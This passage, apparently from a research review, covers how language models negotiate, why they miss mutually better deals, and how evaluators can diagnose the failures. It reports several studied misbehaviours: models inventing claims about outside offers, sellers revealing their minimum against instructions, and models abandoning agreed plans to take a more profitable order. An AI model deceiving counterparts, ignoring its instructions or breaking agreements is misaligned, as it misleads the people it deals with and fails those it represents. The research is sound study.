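Deals should be harder to reach when the buyer's and seller's limits are close together, because a small misjudgment of the other side's limit can use up the whole gain, but the evidence for this is thin. When Bergemann and colleagues sorted the listings by the buyer's maximum, Gemini 2.5 Flash, bargaining with GPT-4.1, missed 21 percent of the deals in the lowest fifth and 6 percent in the highest. But averaged over all its opponents, Gemini's worst result was in the second-lowest fifth, and o3's results hardly varied. A low maximum also often just means that the item is cheap, since the limits were proportional to the item's past prices. The proper comparison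 would hold the item fixed and vary the gap between the two limits.

In *LLM Rationalis?*, Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) had each of four small OpenAI models negotiate a house sale with itself 100 times. The zone of agreement was narrow, with a seller's minimum of $225,000 and a buyer's maximum of $235,000. People in an earlier experiment with the same house had typically settled at $230,000, halfway between the limits. For two of the models, the median price was $225,000, which left the seller with no gain. Sellers often revealed their minimum early, against their instructions. Shah and colleagues report the prices of the deals but not the share of talks that failed, so their results can't show how often a narrow zone leads to an impasse. The results do suggest that a weak negotiator can avoid an impasse by announcing its minimum as the seller, which makes a deal easy to find but lets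 the buyer take the whole surplus by offering exactly that much.

With more than two parties, one refusal can block a deal. In Ali's three-party vote, the second representative's "no" left every group with its fallback. The near-perfect record of flagship models in pairs does not show how often this happens in larger groups. A model in a pair has to satisfy only one counterpart, who can reply with a better offer, while a proposer in a larger group may have to satisfy several at once and may get only one vote.

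## How often do language models settle for a deal that both sides could improve?

In most tests with several terms to settle, language models reach agreement easily but miss value that both sides could have shared. The size of the loss varies widely. The flagship models in Liang and Xu's supply-contract game captured almost all of the attainable surplus, while models of similar or later date left at least a third of it unclaimed when they negotiated purchases and rentals. This variation comes partly from the models and partly from the exercises and how researchers calculate the loss.

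### One efficient deal in 154

Li and colleagues provide the clearest count of dominated agreements, based on 160 negotiations that they scored against the full list of packages. Their September 2026 preprint covers 40 scenarios, each a job offer or a supplier contract. Models from two families negotiated each scenario four times, swapping roles and working under two instructions, one to describe their priorities truthfully and one that allowed them to mislead. Li and colleagues don't name the families, so readers can't tell whether the models were strong or weak for their time.

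The pairs reached a deal in 154 of the 160 negotiations, after about six turns on average. Only one of these deals was on the Pareto frontier. The table compares the deals with a package drawn at random from those acceptable to both sides.

| | Models' deals | Random acceptable package |
|---|---|---|
| On the frontier | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| Joint value lost | 20.5% | 24.1% |
| Best level on the compatible issue | 23.4% | 24.8% |

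The models lost slightly less value than random choice would have, and the difference is statistically reliable. They did no better than chance on the other two measures.

The last row covers the issue on which both sides want the same thing, such as contract length in the five-issue purchase. The pairs missed its best level in 118 deals (76.6 percent). Each of those deals is dominated, because changing that one term would have helped both sides. In the other 36 deals, the pairs got this issue right, but 35 of those deals still fell short of the frontier, so the pairs must have overlooked a trade on other issues. Research on lose-lose agreements found that people often miss shared interests too.

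Deception explains little of the loss. Pairs told to be truthful lost 19.5 percent of the joint value, and pairs allowed to mislead lost 21.6 percent, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

### What a reader could tell about the partner

Li and colleagues then tested whether the models understood what their partners wanted. They gave a model each frozen transcript and one side's private payoff table, and asked it to report the partner's priorities and reservation value, and any issue on which the two sides agreed. Across 2,880 such probes, they changed one thing at a time but never the transcript.

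At baseline, the model named the partner's top priority 51.2 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing. It recognised the compatible issue 36.9 percent of the time. Its estimate of the partner's reservation value was off by an average of 22.9 points on a 100-point scale. The true value was 30, so an error of that size could easily make the model expect the partner to reject an offer the partner would accept. The model's stated confidence was hardly any higher when it was right about the top priority than when it was wrong.

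The most informative probe had the model read the transcript as an outsider with a stake in similar deals, and varied the model's own payoffs. The model named the partner's top priority 66.6 percent of the time when its payoffs matched the partner's, but only 51.6 percent when they were reversed. The evidence about the partner was identical in both cases, so the model must have been attributing some of its own priorities to the partner.

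A negotiator who assumes that the other side shares her priorities will have trouble seeing trades that benefit both. In the five-issue purchase, delivery is worth 35 points to the buyer and 15 to the supplier, while price is worth 15 to the buyer and 35 to the supplier. A buyer who assumes that the supplier has the same weights as she does will think that conceding on price to gain on delivery only moves points from one side to the other, so she has no reason to expect the supplier to welcome the trade.

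Other changes had smaller effects. The model named the top priority 52.5 percent of the time when the researchers rewrote the partner's messages in an assertive tone, and 47.2 percent when they made the tone accommodating. Describing the partner as senior or junior made no difference to this measure.

One weakness of the probes is that a single model answered all of them. Some prompts told it that it was the negotiator and others that it was an outside reader, and it did about equally well under both. Li and colleagues infer that taking part in a negotiation gives a model no advantage in understanding the partner. But the transcript given to "the negotiator" may have been produced by another model, so the comparison tests only the wording of the prompt.

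The same problem affects another of their findings. When asked what its partner believed the model's top priority was, the model matched the partner's answer 72.5 percent of the time, although that answer was correct only 51.2 percent of the time. Li and colleagues conclude that the models follow the conversation better than they follow the partner's thinking. However, the same model also produced the partner's answer, so it was partly predicting itself.

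It is also unclear how much of the lost value these misreadings caused. When Li and colleagues split the deals by how accurately the model read the partner, the more accurate half lost 20.0 percent of the joint value and the less accurate half lost 21.3 percent. However, the more accurate half got the compatible issue right in 26.7 percent of deals, compared with 18.8 percent for the other half. These are correlations, and the researchers measured accuracy only after the talks had ended.

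### Losses that a better price can't repair

*From Chats to Markets* (Liu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on AgenticPay, a set of 160 tasks in which models buy and sell consumer goods, takeaway meals, taxi rides and apartment rentals. The models see photographs and descriptions of what is for sale. They negotiate price and terms such as delivery speed, return policy or lease length, and submit a complete contract every turn. Forty tasks have one buyer and one seller, and the other 120 have several buyers, several sellers or both. Copies of the same model play every role.

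The best model realised an average of 67 percent of the attainable joint surplus in the contracts it agreed to, and the worst realised 57 percent. Claude Sonnet 4.6 came within 5 percentage points of the frontier in 21.2 percent of its deals, and GPT-5.4 in 14.5 percent. The researchers also counted deals that were both close to the frontier and reasonably even. A fully efficient deal counted as reasonably even if each side got at least about 28 percent of the surplus. No model met both criteria in more than 8.9 percent of its deals. Claude's and GPT-5.4's rates were nearly equal, between 8 and 9 percent, because more of Claude's efficient deals were lopsided.

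In the two-party tasks, all of this loss comes from terms other than price, because price cancels out of the joint surplus, as it does when the parties bargain over price alone. Suppose each extra month on a lease costs the tenant $30 in lost flexibility and is worth $50 to the landlord. Each month then adds $20 to the joint surplus, so the best contract has the longest lease allowed and a lower price to compensate the tenant. If the lease can run from 6 to 24 months and the pair settles on 12, they lose $240 in joint surplus, whatever the price.

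The same reasoning applies to every term on a continuous scale, because each additional unit has the same value in AgenticPay. The best level is at one end of the range unless the two sides' values cancel exactly. Splitting the difference on each term looks fair but wastes value nearly every time, since the two sides could use the price to make up for an uneven term.

In tasks with several buyers or sellers, the researchers measure the result against the best contract that any buyer and seller could have signed, so a pair with a perfect contract can still lose points if another match was worth more. Poor matching doesn't seem to be the main problem, since Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview realised only 58 percent of the surplus in two-party tasks, where only one match is possible, compared with 52 percent in the larger markets. These figures count failed talks and contracts worth less to a party than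 its fallback as zero.

Counting those outcomes as zero lowers every model's result.

| Model | Talks that timed out | Share of attainable surplus, all tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.6% | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.5% | 43% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.1% | 41% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct | 5.7% | 35% |
| InternVL3-38B | 8.2% | 29% |

Gemini's share falls from 67 to 54 percent even though almost none of its talks timed out, so most of the drop must come from contracts that left someone worse off than no deal. The prompts may have contributed, because they give each side only a price limit, while whether a contract is acceptable also depends on its other terms. A buyer with a limit of $100 who pays $95 and accepts slow delivery that costs her $10 has stayed within her limit and still lost $5.

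The prompts also require the model to write a private note before every message, estimating the opponent's reservation price and tactics. They don't require an estimate of which terms matter to the opponent, although a model needs that information to find a trade. Removing the notes lowered Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct's overall score by 3.5 points out of 100 in two-party tasks and by 5.7 in markets. But when Liu and colleagues replaced the notes with a more elaborate simulation of the opponent, the score on a sample of 32 tasks rose only from 24.5 to 25.9.

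These overall scores, on which even Gemini got just 42.3 out of 100, combine whether a pair closes a deal, how quickly it does so, and a version of the Nash product. They don't measure efficiency, since a pair that immediately signs a perfectly efficient contract giving one side 90 percent of the surplus would score about 49.

### Comparisons with people

Zhu and colleagues measured value created with a job negotiation, which produced much better deals. Its terms include salary, bonus, start date, location, assignment and benefits. Twenty-three pairs of students realised 87.4 percent of the attainable surplus on average. Thirteen models each negotiated with a copy of themselves 20 times. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 did significantly better than the students, at 94 to 96 percent. Six did significantly worse, with Gemini 2.5 Flash lowest at 75.4 percent, and the other four did not differ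 significantly from the students.

These thirteen models aren't typical, because Zhu and colleagues started with 326 and kept those that passed several tests, including reaching a valid agreement in this same job negotiation.

They also added steps that prompted the models to work out the other side's preferences and plan each round. The signed deals often improved a lot, and no model remained significantly worse than the students. But these averages leave out runs without a verified agreement, which became more common for some models. The last two columns below count each of those runs as zero surplus.

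| Model | Verified deals out of 20, before and after | Surplus in those deals, before | After | Surplus over all 20 runs, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 19, 20 | 80.0% | 90.3% | 76.0% | 90.3% |
| GPT-5 | 19, 19 | 96.0% | 97.0% | 91.2% | 92.2% |
| Grok 3 | 19, 15 | 85.4% | 96.2% | 81.1% | 72.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 20, 12 | 75.4% | 86.0% | 75.4% | 51.6% |

Claude clearly benefited. Grok 3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash may have ended up worse off, although some of their missing runs could be deals the program couldn't verify because the final terms were badly formatted.

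People and models did about equally well in a simpler trading game. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026) paid 216 people to trade coloured chips in groups of three. Each player began with ten chips of every colour. A green chip was worth 50 cents to everyone, while the value of any other colour was private and between 10 cents and a dollar. The players took turns proposing trades, nine in all, and could not talk. The researchers repeated the games with groups of language models and with groups of Bayesian agents, which are programs written for this game.

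A Bayesian agent starts with every combination of chip values the other players might have. It proposes the trade with the largest expected gain for itself, allowing for the chance of refusal, and then rules out values that don't fit the response. For instance, if a player refuses to give up five red chips for five green ones, red must be worth at least 50 cents to that player.

The Bayesian agents captured 74 to 80 percent of the largest gain that a planner who knew everyone's values could have arranged without making anyone worse off. The human participants and OpenAI's GPT-4o captured between 54 and 69 percent, and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro captured 42 to 45 percent. Both models date from 2024, so these figures are weak evidence about current ones. Even the Bayesian agents, which were designed for the game, left at least a fifth of the gains unclaimed. Some of GPT-4o's shortfall was therefore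 probably due to the private values and the limit of nine proposals rather than to poor bargaining.

GPT-4o and the people reached similar totals in different ways. People usually proposed swapping roughly equal numbers of chips. GPT-4o often offered more chips than it asked for, sometimes five for one, and the other copies of GPT-4o usually accepted. It also tended to use up its chips on early trades and then had too few left for better ones later. Offers this generous could leave GPT-4o with a lower total against a tougher opponent.

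### Stronger models create more and take more

In *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues examined what happens when one player is more skilled than the other, which is not the case when both are copies of one model. They ran more than 5,000 games with over 30 models, in groups of up to ten. The models divided items, negotiated treaties or decided how to spend a shared budget. The researchers measured a model's capability by its rating on LMArena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers.

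More capable models increased the joint surplus and also took more of it from weaker ones. According to Zhang and colleagues, play changes from fair to exploitative within the range of current frontier models. Capability gaps did less damage in treaty negotiations than in the other two games. Giving a model more time to reason did not reliably improve its results.

A larger joint surplus can therefore leave one side worse off. In the nine-package purchase, suppose two evenly matched models would agree to the middle deal, worth 50 points to each side. The buyer then switches to a stronger model, and the two sides agree to a middle price with fast delivery, worth 80 points to the buyer and 30 to the supplier. Joint surplus rises from 40 to 50 and the new deal is on the frontier, but the supplier loses 20 points and does no better than its fallback.

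How much of the surplus a stronger negotiator can take may depend on the exercise. When Zhu and colleagues had their students negotiate with GPT-5 over the price of a property, GPT-5 got 60.3 percent of the surplus. In a job negotiation with several issues, the students got 53.8 percent, which was not significantly different from an even split. But the students had just been coached for that kind of negotiation, so the number of issues may not explain the different results.

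### Why the losses differ so much

| Exercise | Negotiators | Unclaimed | Calculated from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job offers and supplier contracts (Li and colleagues) | Two unnamed model families | 20.5% | Total points, signed deals |
| Purchases and rentals (Liu and colleagues) | Five models | 33–43% | Surplus, signed deals |
| Job offer (Zhu and colleagues) | Thirteen models | 4–25% | Surplus, signed deals |
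| Job offer (Zhu and colleagues) | Business students | 13% | Surplus, signed deals |
| Chip trading (Qian and colleagues) | People and GPT-4o | 31–46% | Surplus, all games |
| Chip trading (Qian and colleagues) | Bayesian agents | 20–26% | Surplus, all games |

The loss depends on the strength of the model. In the job negotiation, with the same exercise and scoring, the loss ranged from 4 percent for GPT-5 to 25 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash. So a difference between models could be enough to explain why one study finds a loss near zero and another finds 20 percent.

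It can't explain the results for purchases and rentals. Gemini 3 Pro left less than 5 percent of the surplus unclaimed in the job negotiation, while its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, left a third unclaimed in AgenticPay. A newer version is unlikely to have become that much worse at bargaining, so the cause is more likely to be something in the tasks, the prompts or the benchmark used for the larger markets.

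The number of things to trade also seems to matter. When Qian and colleagues increased the kinds of chip in their game from two to four, people, language models and Bayesian agents all captured a smaller share of the possible gains. In the supply contracts, by contrast, the joint surplus depended only on the size of the order, so the pair had a single number to get right. None of these studies varied the number of issues in a conversation between current models, so the size of the effect there is unknown.

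Some of the differences come from how the loss is calculated. Li and colleagues appear to calculate it as a share of both sides' total points, without first subtracting the fallbacks. In the five-issue purchase, the best total is 140 points, of which 60 are fallbacks and 80 are surplus. A loss of 20.5 percent of the total is about 29 points, or 36 percent of the surplus. Measured as a share of surplus, their models did about as badly as those in AgenticPay, and worse than any of the thirteen in the job negotiation.

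The share of deals on the frontier is even harder to compare, because Li and colleagues require an exact match and Liu and colleagues allow a margin of 5 points. Yet an exact standard doesn't always produce a figure near zero. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) also lists every possible contract for negotiations that don't involve chance, and for several pairs of models, the average over three contracts was on or close to the frontier.

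The effect of hidden preferences is the hardest to isolate. The supply-contract prompt disclosed most of what the pair needed to work out the best order, while in the other exercises each side saw only its own payoffs. Li and colleagues' instruction to be truthful does not replace open payoff tables, because a truthful partner may still not mention what matters, and the other side may not ask. A direct test would be to run the same scenarios with the same models twice, once with private tables and once with both tables visible. If the loss disappeared when both tables were visible, the models could evidently do the arithmetic, and their difficulty would be learning what the other side wants.

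## Did the model misunderstand the game or bargain badly?

In the nine-package purchase, the buyer's agent could have ended up with the middle deal, worth 50 points to each side instead of 60, in at least five ways:

- It misread its own sheet. If it mixed up the two issues and thought that price was worth up to 60 points and delivery up to 40, a high price with fast delivery would look worth 40, and the middle deal 50.
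- It read the sheet correctly but made an arithmetic error that put the middle deal above 60.
- It misjudged the partner. It assumed that the supplier cared most about slow delivery, so it never proposed a fast one.
- It lost track of what they had agreed. The two settled on a high price with fast delivery, and the agent then submitted an earlier proposal.
- It took a deliberate hard line. It held out for a middle price with fast delivery, worth 80 points, and when the supplier kept refusing, they split the difference just before the deadline.

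The cause of a loss matters to the firm that has to correct the agent and to anyone who uses these games to study conflict between AI systems. An agent that can't add would also lose points on a task with no other party, such as filling in an order form, so its losses are poor evidence about how it deals with others. It makes sense to call a loss a strategic failure only if the agent understood the rules and its own payoffs and still chose badly given what it could know about the other side.

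### Six checks, from weak help to strong

*Are LLMs Effective Negotiators?* (Kwon, Weiss and colleagues, 2024) tests some of these abilities separately. It divides negotiation into understanding the conversation, inferring the partner's motives, reasoning strategically and communicating well, and evaluates language models across the stages of a typical negotiation. Such a test shows what a model can do when asked directly. To find out why a model lost points in a negotiation, the evaluator also has to change something about the negotiation and run it again.

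For the buyer in the purchase, a sequence of checks might look like this.

| Check | Example | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Quiz the model on its own payoffs | What is fast delivery worth to you? (60) | Reading the sheet |
| Compare an offer with its fallback | Is a middle price with slow delivery better than no deal? (No, 20 against 30) | Knowing when to walk away |
| Rank complete packages | Is the middle deal better than a high price with fast delivery? (No, 50 against 60) | Adding up and comparing |
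| Ask for the partner's priorities | Which issue matters more to the supplier? (Price) | Understanding the partner |
| Supply the partner's payoffs | Add the supplier's sheet to the prompt | Whether missing information caused the loss |
| Supply the frontier | List the packages that no other package dominates | Whether the search for a better deal caused the loss |

The evaluator should give the questions to a separate copy of the model, since answering them might remind the negotiator of something it had overlooked. If the copy answers one incorrectly, the evaluator adds the correct answer to the negotiator's prompt and repeats the negotiation enough times to tell an improvement from luck.

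The first form of help that removes the loss suggests its source. If the pair starts signing at (60, 60) once each side has a list of its own package totals, the problem was probably arithmetic. If they reach that deal only after each side sees its partner's score sheet, they probably lacked information about each other. If they still sign the middle deal after seeing the Pareto frontier, the remaining explanations are that they lost track of an agreement, took a hard line, or wanted something other than points.

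The order matters because the later aids also provide the same help as the earlier ones. With a list of the frontier, the model doesn't have to do the arithmetic or guess its partner's preferences, so an evaluator who started there would learn very little from a success. One fault can also mask another. If a model can't add and lacks information about its partner's preferences, the totals alone won't help, and the partner's sheet will then seem to have fixed everything.

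An aid can also hint at what to choose. The frontier in the purchase has one even package, at (60, 60), and four lopsided ones. A model that understood nothing about the game might pick the even one, or assume it should choose from any list the evaluator provides. The evaluator can check for this by giving other copies of the model a list of the same length that includes the middle deal but leaves out the best one. If those copies choose from their list just as readily, the list itself was steering them. Not every aid steers a model, since Ali's proposer made the same offer after it could see how many groups each plan would benefit.

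### An opponent with known rules

When two language models negotiate, a poor result is hard to attribute to either one because each responds to the other's mistakes. *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem in TERMS-Bench by replacing one side with a simulated opponent. The two sides bargain over a single price for a limited number of rounds. The model knows its own limit but not the opponent's type, meaning its reservation value, urgency and stance (conciliatory, neutral or aggressive).

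The opponent follows fixed formulas with some randomness. A simulated seller, for example, lowers its price by a fraction λ of the distance to its minimum:

next price = last price − λ × (last price − minimum) + noise

Suppose the minimum is $200 and the seller last asked for $300. With medium urgency, a neutral stance and no recent concessions from the buyer, λ is 0.26, so the seller next asks for about $274. If the seller is aggressive and the buyer has conceded a tenth of the allowed price range every turn, λ can fall to 0.06, and the seller asks for $294. A buyer who recognises an aggressive opponent can therefore do better by conceding more slowly.

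Another language model, GPT-5.2, puts each decision into words but can't change it. The simulator has six settings, which vary how strongly the opponent reacts to recent offers and whether its tone reliably reflects its stance. One setting adds a lot of noise, and another makes the opponent a bully. Thirteen models each played the same 1,800 negotiations, a third of which had no ZOPA. These are the results for six of the models and for a simple rule that concedes 30 percent of the remaining distance to its limit with every offer.

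| | Deals reached when possible | Own share of available surplus |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.3% | 69.4% |
| GLM-5.1 | 95.1% | 68.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.2% | 66.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.2% | 60.6% |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 99.9% | 52.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.2% | 18.9% |
| Simple rule | 99.9% | 38.7% |

Every model except GPT-4o-mini reached a deal in at least 95 percent of the negotiations where one was possible. Where no deal was possible, the published rates imply one false deal in 7,800 attempts. The haggling models from 2025 had a worse record, although o3 may have been more persuasive than a simulated bully. The models differed much more in how much of the surplus they won.

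That score is the agent's own surplus, so it measures value claimed. Price is the only issue, so any surplus the model fails to win in a deal goes to the opponent. Doubao missed about 1 in 1,000 possible deals and Claude Opus 4.6 missed about 7 in 1,000, so Doubao's negotiations lost slightly less joint surplus, even though Doubao won much less for its own side. Only GPT-4o-mini lost a large amount of joint surplus, because it missed nearly half of the possible deals.

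### Splitting the gap into three parts

Because the opponent's rules are known, a program can calculate how to bargain against it. This reference policy works backwards from the last round. At each step it compares accepting the current price, quitting, and making each possible offer:

value of an offer = chance of acceptance × gain + chance of a counteroffer × value of continuing

Suppose a buyer would pay up to $230 and the seller asks for $215, so accepting is worth $15. An offer of $205 would gain $25 if the seller accepted it. If the seller is equally likely to accept or make a counteroffer, and continuing after a counteroffer is worth $10, the offer is worth 0.5 × $25 + 0.5 × $10 = $17.50. This is more than $15, so the policy makes the offer. Because the opponent's type is hidden, the policy averages over the possible types, weighted by their probabilities, and updates those probabilities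 after every reply.

Zhang and colleagues then ran the models under three conditions. In the ordinary run, the model had to work out the opponent's type from its prices and messages. In another, it received the exact probabilities of each type every round. In a third, it received the true type. The differences divide the gap between the model and the reference policy:

- Inference is the gain from receiving the exact probabilities.
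- Uncertainty is the further gain from learning the true type.
- Control is what still separates the model from the reference policy after that.

If a model earned 40 points in the ordinary run, 44 when given the probabilities and 55 when given the true type, and the reference policy earned 60, then inference would account for 4 points of the 20-point gap, uncertainty for 11 and control for 5.

The published results for three models are below. Two entries, 8 and −31 percent, follow from the rule that each row must sum to 100.

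| Model | Surplus relative to the reference policy | Inference | Uncertainty | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 22% | −6% | 8% | 98% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76% | 18% | 53% | 29% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 73% | 1% | 130% | −31% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models fail for different reasons. GPT-4o-mini did badly even when given the opponent's type, so its main problem was choosing what to do. Claude Opus 4.7 did much better when given the opponent's type, so its problem was handling uncertainty about the opponent. Claude Opus 4.6 had both problems to some degree, and some trouble with inference.

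GPT-4o-mini's entry is negative because it earned less with the exact probabilities than without them. Claude Opus 4.7's is negative because it earned more than the reference policy once it knew the opponent's true type. The reference policy never learns that type, and its coarse grid of types and prices makes it slightly worse than a true optimum, so the model could beat it without bargaining better than the best possible player.

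For the same reason, the uncertainty component is not simply bad luck. The reference policy faces the same uncertainty and still earns more than the models do in the ordinary run. It appears to work from the same probabilities that the models received. If so, missing information about the opponent's type can't explain the gap between the policy and a model that has those probabilities. That gap is the sum of uncertainty and control, which comes to 106 percent of the original gap for GPT-4o-mini, 82 percent for Claude Opus 4.6 and 99 percent for Claude Opus 4.7. On this reading, the main weakness of all three models was acting on probabilities.

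Some of the gap between the models and the reference policy may be due to missing information, since the reference policy uses the opponent's formulas and the models have to predict the opponent's responses without them. But when a further test revealed hidden details of the simulator, the leading models still closed only a limited part of the gap.

Other results also suggest that the models have more trouble using information than getting it. Grok 4.20 had the most accurate beliefs about its opponents but won only 60.1 percent of the surplus. All thirteen models earned less when the opponent's tone gave accurate clues to its stance than when the tone was neutral, and Claude Opus 4.6 had one of the two largest losses, about 6 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues think that friendly messages led the models to concede too much and that pressure disrupted their bargaining. So an evaluator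 can't assume that an aid will help, or that a model already knew something just because telling it made no difference.

### Knowing what the partner wants

A game about price alone can't show whether a model uses information about its partner to find a trade that benefits both. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a car sale that had ten terms, including price, delivery, colour and warranty. Copies of the open model Qwen3-235B played both sides. In some runs, one or both sides received a summary that ranked the other's preferences as critical, important or flexible.

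Each condition had 100 negotiations. A payoff of 0 is the fallback, and 1 is that party's ideal contract.

| Who received the summary | Buyer's payoff | Seller's payoff | Talks that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both sides | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

The summary didn't reliably help the side that received it. When only the seller had it, the buyer's payoff rose, while the seller's fell by an amount that could be due to chance. The payoffs appear to cover only signed deals. If each failed negotiation counts as zero, the two payoffs sum to 0.95 when neither side has the summary and 0.87 when only the seller does, so giving it to the seller may have made the pair worse off. But the failure rates are noisy. A second set of 100 negotiations, apparently under the same conditions as the first row,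 failed 5 percent of the time instead of 13.

The models had understood the summaries. Another language model read their private reasoning and checked which of the partner's five strongest preferences they had identified. Informed buyers were more than 70 percent accurate by the middle of the negotiation. One informed buyer listed the seller's three main priorities before anyone made an offer.

Cosentino and colleagues then looked at cases where a model changed its offer in a direction it believed the partner would like. A good trader would ask for something in return, so the new offer should also improve the terms that matter most to the model. On average, those terms stayed about the same or got worse. Sellers who gave up their preferred car model or interior got almost no extra money for it, less than $1,000 on average. The final price depended much more on the first price mentioned than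 on how much either side cared about price.

This measure could miss a trade that takes two turns, in which a model concedes now and gains later. But such a trade would still leave the model with a better contract, and the informed sellers didn't get better contracts. The prompts may also have encouraged soft bargaining, since they told both sides that making a deal was important and later told them to converge.

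One test of whether the models just needed more structure required them to fill in a plan before every offer, stating one thing to concede and one to demand in return. The plans didn't bring the deals closer to the frontier. In one negotiation, the buyer offered a 15 percent down payment in exchange for a $7,000 trade-in allowance on its old car. The seller replied by adding accessories and demanding that the allowance go back to $5,000. Each proposal made sense by itself, but the seller's took away the higher allowance the buyer had asked for in return for the down payment.

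The models failed to turn their knowledge into an advantage for their own side, but the knowledge still led to less wasteful deals. When both sides had the summary, the average distance to the frontier fell by more than a third, from 0.084 to 0.053, and it fell by about as much when DeepSeek-R1 replaced Qwen. Much of the distance remained, perhaps because a three-tier ranking is too coarse to show exactly which trades are worthwhile.

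This aid was also partly a hint, because the summary included advice on using it, such as demanding concessions in return for whatever the other side needs most. The advice alone probably doesn't explain the improvement, because uninformed models got similar advice from the plan, without the partner's preferences, and their average distance was 0.095, no better than before.

### Both sides' goals in view

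The previous section proposed running the same negotiations twice, once with private tables and once with both tables visible. Yao, Zou and Hawkins (2026) did something close to this in *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard*. Two models share a supply of resources such as wood and stone, and each has private projects to complete. A project might need three units of wood and two of stone and earn 50 points. The models exchange up to five messages each, then place their orders at the same time. If their combined orders exceed the supply of any resource, both get nothing. Each pair plays four rounds.

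The researchers kept only scenarios that every model had solved alone, in one attempt, with all the information. This makes weak arithmetic an unlikely cause of failure, but one success doesn't prove that a model would solve the scenario every time. They also ran games without messages. When the two sides' goals conflicted most, pairs that couldn't talk got 18.0 percent of the best joint reward, compared with 63.2 percent for pairs that could, so talking helped.

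For one pairing, GPT-5 mini with Qwen 3.5 Flash, the researchers then showed both sides all the projects from the start.

| | Private projects | All projects visible |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the best joint reward | 79.6% | 85.3% |
| Rounds with the best joint result | 52.9% | 50.0% |
| Rounds in which orders exceeded supply | 12.3% | 8.1% |
| Wasteful equal splits | 5.0% | 1.7% |
| Poor plans repeated in the next round | 23.1% | 46.7% |
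| Abandoned agreements | 14.8% | 13.8% |

Openness recovered a little over a quarter of the lost reward. It nearly eliminated wasteful equal splits, which suggests that the models had been splitting evenly because they lacked information about what the other side needed. But pairs reached the best result no more often than before, and they became twice as likely to repeat a poor plan they could have improved. Yao and colleagues suggest that the pairs settled on a plan early and then had no apparent reason to reopen it.

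Hard bargaining can't easily explain the remaining shortfall. In some scenarios, both sides could get their individual maximum at the same time, so neither could gain by holding out. Even in these scenarios, with all projects visible, pairs found the best result in only 64.4 percent of rounds, down from 69.4 percent. The models could solve these problems alone and had the same information when paired, so the most likely cause is how they made and carried out joint plans.

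Sometimes the models agreed on a workable plan and then didn't follow it. In the main experiment, a judge model found an abandoned agreement in 41.7 percent of the rounds in which orders exceeded supply. In some of these, the model that had proposed the split worked out its order from scratch, without mentioning the proposal in its private reasoning. In others, the model noticed that a different order would earn it more and placed that instead. The first looks like forgetting and the second like breaking a promise, but both lead to the same joint outcome.

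The judge's labels are less certain than the scores. Yao and colleagues compared the labels with human ones for 40 rounds and found moderate agreement for most categories, after allowing for chance. These failures also depend on the rules, because nothing in the conversation was binding. In Bergemann and colleagues' haggling game, a program records an accepted package as final. A model can still misremember an offer there, but it can't accidentally carry out a deal other than the one it accepted.

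### Why a stated reason is weak evidence

The reason a model gives in the transcript may be misleading, though it would be easier to rely on, because negotiators have an incentive to mislead each other about their reasons. Shah and colleagues found that some models, most often OpenAI's o4-mini, invented claims about their fallbacks. For example, a buyer that says it refused $210 because another seller will take $190 may have made up the other seller.

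Actions can be just as ambiguous. *LLM Agents for Bargaining with Utility-based Feedback* (2025) describes a buyer, played by GPT-4o-mini, that offered $350. When the seller refused and asked for $375, the buyer lowered its offer and still got a deal. It may have forgotten that a buyer should raise its offers, or it may have been punishing the refusal. The deal doesn't show which, because a confused move can also succeed against a seller who concedes easily.

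Private reasoning is more useful because the other side can't see it, so there is less point in lying. But it may not describe what drove the decision. Cosentino and colleagues' models wrote down the partner's priorities correctly, yet their final prices mostly followed the opening price. And if a model never mentions an earlier promise in its reasoning, it may have forgotten the promise or just not written it down.

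An evaluator can test a stated reason by changing the fact it depends on. If the buyer says it refused because it had a better offer elsewhere, the evaluator can make that offer worse and repeat the negotiation. If the buyer still refuses $210, the stated reason was probably not the real one.

Such tests work well for detecting misreading and arithmetic errors, because the questions have correct answers that the evaluator can supply. They work fairly well for detecting missing information about the partner, as long as the aid doesn't also contain advice. They are much worse at distinguishing a forgotten agreement from a broken one, or a deliberate hard line from a clumsy one, because those differ mainly in what the model was trying to do. Yao and colleagues leave separating such breakdowns from rational defection to future work.

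If the opponent is simulated, the evaluator knows how likely it was to concede. The evaluator can then at least check whether holding out had a higher expected gain than accepting, even without knowing why the model held out.

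## Which party caused the loss?

Suppose the buyer in the nine-package purchase proposes a high price with fast delivery in every round. The supplier insists each time on a high price with slow delivery, which would leave the buyer with 0 points. The talks collapse, and the pair loses all 60 points of joint surplus. The score would have been the same if the buyer had been the stubborn one.

Lost surplus measures the pair's performance, because neither agent can realise any surplus alone. An evaluator who counts the loss against both agents makes a reasonable agent look as bad as an unreasonable opponent. To find out which agent to fix, the evaluator has to examine what each one did, and preferably rerun the negotiation with one agent's behaviour changed.

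### The representative who voted no

In Ali's three-way vote, the proposer alone chose what to put on the ballot and had two plans available that would have benefited everyone. The second representative, here called the requester, had publicly asked for such a plan. The requester's binding "no" was enough to leave all three groups with their fallbacks, so anyone who looked only at the ballot would probably blame the requester.

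| Plan | Proposer's group | Requester's group | Third group | Groups that gain | Joint surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requested | 51 | 58 | 60 | 3 | 44 |
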